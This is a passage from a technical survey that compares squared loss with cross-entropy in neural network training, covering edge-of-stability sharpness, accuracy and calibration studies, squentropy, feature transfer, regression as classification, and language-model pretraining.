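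Flatness also means something different under the two losses. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, studied networks with a single input and noisy labels. Under squared loss, every solution that fits the noise exactly is sharp, so a large step size rules these solutions out. Under logistic loss, for any labels on $n$ evenly spaced points, they construct a network that fits the labels with outputs of size $M$ and has sharpness at most of order $(n^2 M + 1)e^{-M}$. As $M$ grows, the sharpness approaches zero even though the network overfits completely. Flatness still limits overfitting in regions where the network is uncertain. Low sharpness at the end of cross-entropy training may therefore reflect only confident predictions.

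### Language models

The late fall in sharpness depends on confident predictions, and a language model can't be confident about most of its text. For a context with three possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to each logit add up to $1 - (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62$, even when the model predicts perfectly. If one token has a probability of 0.99, the total is only about 0.02. Sharpness depends on an average over all contexts, so the uncertain ones keep it from collapsing. By this argument, a language model trained in a single pass over its data should behave more like a model whose cross-entropy loss has a finite minimum than like one trained on separable data.

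Language models usually train with Adam or AdamW, which need a different threshold. Adam rescales each parameter, so the relevant sharpness is that of the rescaled loss. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), it settles at

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1},$$

where $\beta_1$ is Adam's momentum. For $\beta_1 = 0.9$ this is $38/\eta$. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising while the rescaled one stays at this level.

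In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied language models with up to 787 million parameters. At many points in training, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further steps at different learning rates. After they removed the effect of negative curvature, the simulation in one example was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. Most of the points they tested showed a similarly sharp transition near the actual learning rate, so the models were training at the edge of stability.

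Negative curvature makes the quadratic approximation diverge at any learning rate. It was present throughout training, though its largest magnitude was less than a tenth of the sharpness. It can come only from the residual term of the Hessian, because the Gauss-Newton term is never negative under either loss. The residual term vanishes in a network that fits its data exactly, but many residuals stay large in a language model.

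The edge of stability disappeared when the batch size was small or the learning rate had become small enough, for example after the usual decay at the end of training. A lower learning rate raises the stability threshold, and the sharpness may not have time to rise to it. The final sharpness of a language model therefore need not match the threshold for its final learning rate. This mismatch comes from the learning-rate schedule, not from the fading curvature that separates the two losses in image classifiers. A language model that memorises a small text over many passes would become confident about nearly every token, and its sharpness should then fall late in training, as it does in image classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

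## Accuracy, calibration and transfer of networks trained with each loss

Experiments on step size and curvature follow a network through training, while other researchers have trained classifiers to the end under each loss and measured only the finished networks. These comparisons include modern architectures and realistic tasks that theory does not cover, but they reveal little about how the networks changed during training.

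### Accuracy on 28 tasks

In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) replaced cross-entropy with squared loss in ten architectures for language, speech and vision. They removed the softmax, adjusted the learning rate where necessary, and otherwise kept published settings tuned for cross-entropy. Networks trained with squared loss were at least as accurate in 22 of 28 tasks. Most of the advantage remained when they trained these networks for only as many epochs as cross-entropy had needed.

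| Task | Classes | Model | Cross-entropy accuracy (%) | Squared-loss accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 2 | Fine-tuned BERT | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| Next character (text8) | 27 | Transformer-XL | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| Next text unit (enwik8) | 204 | Transformer-XL | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Wide residual network | 96.3 | 95.9 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
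| ImageNet | 1,000 | EfficientNet | 77.0 | 74.6 |

The count of 22 overstates the independent evidence. Hui and Belkin counted the word error and character error of one speech model as two tasks. Six other tasks involve fine-tuning BERT, a language model pretrained with cross-entropy, so training with squared loss lasted only three to five epochs. BERT's gain on the paraphrase task amounts to about 30 of roughly 1,700 test examples. Still, the results refute the common belief that squared loss produces clearly worse classifiers. Similarly, support vector machines relied almost exclusively on hinge loss until Ryan Rifkin found in a 2002 thesis that squared loss worked essentially as well.

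Cross-entropy did slightly better in vision, mostly because of EfficientNet. That network reached 75.1% training accuracy under squared loss and 81.4% under cross-entropy, so the gap was already present on the training data. Neither loss brought an ImageNet network near zero training error, so these runs can't show which zero-error solution each loss selects. On CIFAR-10, the wide residual network reached 100% training accuracy under both losses. The two trained versions misclassified about 370 and 410 of the 10,000 test images, but the images they got wrong could be largely different.

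Squared loss also gave less variation in accuracy across random seeds in 21 of the 28 tasks, with five seeds per task. However, accuracy is a poor measure of how much training depends on the starting weights, because networks with similar accuracy can make different predictions. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses. For every loss, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was below 0.2 points, but even the two most similar networks in the collection made different predictions on 13.9% of the validation images.

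### What rescaling changes

Ordinary squared loss trains slowly when there are many classes. For most tasks with 42 or more, Hui and Belkin therefore used a rescaled version,

$$\frac1K\Big[\kappa\,(z_y - M)^2 + \sum_{j\neq y} z_j^2\Big],$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $z_y$ is the correct logit, $\kappa$ is the weight on its error and $M$ is its target. Ordinary squared loss has $\kappa = M = 1$. They used $\kappa = 1$ and $M = 15$ for two speech tasks with 42 and 52 classes, and $\kappa = 15$ and $M = 30$ for 1,000 classes.

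Rescaling helps because it makes the initial derivative with respect to the correct logit about as large as it is under cross-entropy. When all logits are zero, the squared-loss derivative is $-2\kappa M/K$. With 1,000 classes, this is $-0.002$ for the ordinary version and $-0.9$ for the rescaled one, while the cross-entropy derivative is $-0.999$.

A higher learning rate could also make the push larger, but $M$ effectively rescales the outputs as well. Taking $M^2$ out of the bracket leaves $\kappa(z_y/M - 1)^2 + \sum_{j\neq y}(z_j/M)^2$, which is a squared loss with targets of 0 and 1 on outputs divided by $M$. Atanasov and colleagues moved networks from lazy training towards feature learning by dividing the output, so a larger $M$ should have the same effect if the learning rate is suitable.

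A larger $M$ also weakens the relative influence of the starting weights. In the two-weight model with training features $(2,1)$, starting from $(0,0)$ and $(1,-2)$ gives test outputs of 2 and 3 when the target is 5, and 60 and 61 when it is 150. Tuning $M$ for accuracy therefore also changes the size of the initialization relative to the targets, which squared-loss theory identifies as a factor that helps determine the solution.

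The weight $\kappa$ does not affect the endpoint of a linear model that fits its data exactly, because every error is zero there. It matters when the labels conflict. If a class is correct with probability $p$, the best logit is

$$z = M\,\frac{\kappa p}{\kappa p + 1 - p}.$$

With $\kappa = 1$ this is $Mp$, which is proportional to the probability. With $\kappa = 15$, a class with a probability of 0.1 gets 63% of the full target.

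Squared loss matched cross-entropy on ImageNet only after this tuning, and ResNet-50 needed 50% more training steps to do so. Kornblith and colleagues retuned the same loss and got $\kappa = 9$ and $M = 60$. Squared loss did worse on enwik8, which has 204 classes, but this result is harder to interpret because Hui and Belkin left the loss unscaled there and list a learning rate ten times lower than for cross-entropy. Either choice might explain the gap. With many classes, the squared loss that competes with cross-entropy in practice differs slightly from the one most theorems describe.

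### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often it is correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

On this measure, published results for squared loss point in opposite directions. Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, report a calibration error of 75.0% for a squared-loss network on MNIST and 1.6% for a cross-entropy network with the same accuracy. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers*, found the reverse on CIFAR images:

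| Data set and network | Cross-entropy calibration error | Squared-loss calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 9.4% | 6.8% |

The disagreement comes mostly from how each group turned outputs into probabilities. Hui and colleagues applied the softmax to logits trained with squared loss towards 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With ten classes, even a perfect fit then gives a confidence of only $e/(e+9)$, about 0.23. The MNIST network has 97.7% accuracy, and the gap between that and 23% is almost exactly the reported calibration error.

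The best output under ordinary squared loss is already the class probability, so it needs no softmax. Hu and colleagues used one target point for each class, spaced as far apart as possible on a sphere (for two classes, $1$ and $-1$), and calculated the probabilities from the outputs with a linear formula. Some of these estimates can fall below 0 or above 1.

Cross-entropy networks tend to be overconfident because their logits keep growing during training. Dividing the logits by a constant corrects much of this without changing any predicted class. When Kornblith and colleagues fitted the constant on held-out images, the calibration error of their cross-entropy networks fell from 7.3% to 2.7%. A difference in calibration is therefore weak evidence that two losses lead to different features, since much of it can come from the scale of the outputs.

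Hu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for squared loss. Their theorems cover very wide two-class networks with one hidden layer, trained in the lazy regime with a penalty on the weights. If the true probability varies smoothly between 0 and 1, the network's estimate converges to it everywhere, with an error of order $n^{-1/(4d-2)}$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. At this rate, halving the error when $d = 10$ takes $2^{38}$ (about 275 billion) times as much data.

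Cross-entropy cannot offer the same guarantee as squared loss, because a network whose logits never exceed $C$ in size cannot express a probability above $e^C/(1+e^C)$. For $C = 10$, however, this limit is 0.99995, so the unavoidable error is tiny.

Classification is easier than estimating probabilities. If a gap separates the two classes, the theorems guarantee that a wide enough network makes no errors on new data, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. They also guarantee that the decision boundary stays at least a fixed distance from both classes. These results show that squared loss works well in this regime, but not that cross-entropy works worse.

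A decision boundary far from the data should make a network harder to fool with small changes to an image. Hu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Under a standard gradient-based attack that changes each pixel by at most 2/255, accuracy was 30.5% with squared loss and 8.8% with cross-entropy. Under a stronger combination of attacks, it was 4.1% and 2.7%, so most of the apparent advantage came from the weakness of the first attack. When they trained the networks on attacked images, squared loss was still about three percentage points more accurate under the stronger attack.

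### A loss that combines the two

Hui and colleagues propose "squentropy", which adds to cross-entropy the average squared logit of the wrong classes:

$$-\log p_y + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y} z_j^2 .$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. The added term removes this freedom and keeps the wrong logits near zero. For a single example with freely adjustable logits, the best value for each wrong logit is $-(1-p_y)/2$, which is never below $-0.5$. The correct logit can still grow without limit, so the loss, like cross-entropy, has no minimum at finite logits.

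Squentropy had the best or equal best accuracy in 24 of 34 tasks and the lowest calibration error in 26 of 32. The calibration result overstates its advantage over squared loss, because the calibration error of many squared-loss networks reflects the misplaced softmax. The comparison with cross-entropy is fairer. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, squentropy reduced calibration error from 17.9% to 10.9% and raised accuracy from 76.7% to 77.5%. It was more accurate than cross-entropy on 86 of 121 small tabular datasets, but the average gain was only 0.4 points. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that the gain on any one task is often not significant.

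### Transfer to new tasks

The losses differ more in the features they produce. Kornblith and colleagues froze the ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier on their last-layer features for images from eight other data sets.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed features (%) | 92.4 | 82.2 |
| Food-101, fixed features (%) | 74.6 | 39.8 |
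| Stanford Cars, fixed features (%) | 60.3 | 15.3 |
| Oxford Pets, fixed features (%) | 92.0 | 84.7 |
| Average of eight data sets after retraining the whole network (%) | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Class separation on ImageNet (0 to 1) | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Class separation is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between all images. Squared loss packed each ImageNet class much more tightly than cross-entropy did, which discarded differences within a class that are useful for other tasks. Accuracy dropped most on telling car models apart and only a little on Oxford Pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds are ImageNet classes. Inception v3, a second architecture, showed the same pattern.

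Networks trained with different losses had similar internal representations through roughly the first two thirds of their layers, but the representations diverged after that. Retraining the whole network on a new task changes the later layers anyway, which probably explains why the gap nearly closes.

The tight classes resemble neural collapse, which other researchers found under both losses when they trained small-scale classifiers for long enough. On ImageNet, the cross-entropy networks stayed far from neural collapse. Their class separation peaked early in training and then fell, so training somewhat longer would probably not have closed the gap.

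These results are strong evidence that networks with equal accuracy can have different features, but weaker evidence about why, because the squared-loss networks also trained for longer (196 epochs, against 146 for cross-entropy) and had a target of 60 for the correct class. Kornblith and colleagues also varied a temperature in a form of cross-entropy that normalizes the last-layer features and weights. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.24 to 0.77 and cut accuracy on Stanford Cars from 62.9% to 25.7%. Changing the scale of the outputs can therefore produce most of the same change without squared loss.

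The two losses also led to different predictions. Kornblith and colleagues took a majority vote of eight networks for each loss, which averages out much of the randomness of the starting weights. The cross-entropy and squared-loss votes still disagreed on 11.5% of the images, even though the average accuracy of single networks differed by only 0.2 points between the losses.

### Regression recast as classification

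Squared loss is the default for regression, but practitioners often do better by dividing the target's range into bins and training a classifier to predict the right bin. They then average the bin centres, weighted by the predicted probabilities, to get a numerical prediction.

Stewart, Bach and colleagues (2022), in *Regression as Classification*, offer an explanation based on the different solutions that the two losses favour. They studied two-layer ReLU networks with one input, where each hidden unit contributes a function with one kink and the positions of the kinks are the features. They looked for the smallest output weights that fit every target exactly for squared loss, or that put the correct bin's logit at least 1 above every other logit for cross-entropy.

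They proved that the squared-loss problem has a solution with kinks only at the two end points and where the line through the data changes slope. The cross-entropy problem has one with kinks only at the end points and where neighbouring examples fall into different bins. For the function $|x|$ sampled at nine evenly spaced points from $-1$ to 1, the squared-loss solution needs kinks only at $-1$, 0 and 1. With five bins, every pair of neighbours falls into different bins, so the cross-entropy solution can have kinks at all nine points.

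Stewart and colleagues suggest that a network may have difficulty finding the few positions that squared loss requires. In their synthetic experiments, two-layer networks underfit with squared loss, but deeper ones did not. The proof also simplifies the weight penalty and does not cover how training reaches the solution, so it is at most a partial explanation.

The largest practical tests come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A value function estimates the future reward of an action, and its training targets come partly from an older copy of the same network. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, replaced squared loss with cross-entropy over bins. In their best variant, the target is a bell curve spread over about six neighbouring bins. The gains were large in several domains:

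| Domain | Improvement over squared loss |
|---|---|
| Single Atari games, mixture-of-experts networks | 30% |
| Many Atari games at once, residual networks | 1.8 to 2.1 times the score |
| Robot manipulation, transformers | 67% |
| Chess without search, a transformer with 270 million parameters | 70%, measured by the gap to the Stockfish chess engine |
| The word game Wordle, a language-model agent | 40% |

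They attribute the gains mainly to noisy targets and to targets that change during training. The bounded cross-entropy residual is one plausible mechanism, since it limits how strongly a badly wrong target can affect an update. But the loss was not the only change, because the network now has many outputs instead of one and the bell curve smooths the target. These experiments show that squared loss can be a real handicap for large transformers when the targets are unreliable numbers rather than fixed labels.

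### Transformers and language-model pretraining

There appear to be no large-scale tests of squared loss in language-model pretraining. The closest evidence among the comparisons above is the pair of Transformer-XL runs on text8 and enwik8, each with about 90 million training tokens and at most 204 classes. Hui and Belkin measured only accuracy in those runs, but a language model also needs good probabilities for tokens other than the most likely one.

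Extrapolating from small vocabularies is risky. With 50,000 tokens, the initial gradient on the correct logit has a magnitude of 0.00004 under ordinary squared loss, compared with almost 1 under cross-entropy. The two losses also penalize errors on rare tokens differently. If a token has a true probability of 0.001 and the model gives it 0.0001, the added squared error is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, including the factor of $\frac12$. The added cross-entropy is about 0.0014, or 3,500 times as much. Squared loss would therefore do little to train a model to make such distinctions.

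*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) develops its theory for squared error and tests it on models trained with cross-entropy. The paper argues that the two losses behave alike only when predictions are nearly optimal, and that typical language-model training is far from that point. It therefore uses the experiments to check the theory's qualitative predictions, not its exact scaling exponents. The linear classifier of Tsiolis and colleagues is more encouraging because its middle stage has the same exponent under both losses, but it learns no features.

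The choice of loss can affect which architecture theorists study. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) analyses a small transformer whose raw outputs are already probabilities. A softmax would distort them, so the experiments use squared error without one. An extra layer could learn to take logarithms and so undo the distortion, but the paper leaves that version, trained with cross-entropy, to future work.

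*ConvergeFlow* (2026) compares the two losses directly on a flow model, an unusual kind of language model that generates text by gradually transforming noise into the vectors that represent tokens. Two copies of one pretrained model continued training for 200,000 steps, one with squared error and one with cross-entropy. Squared error steadily lowered the perplexity of the generated text, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model, while cross-entropy left it near its starting value. In a further test that swapped the losses halfway, cross-entropy reversed gains that squared error had made. However, both runs used identical settings, which may have suited one loss better. Flow models also differ too much from ordinary next-token predictors for the ranking to carry over.
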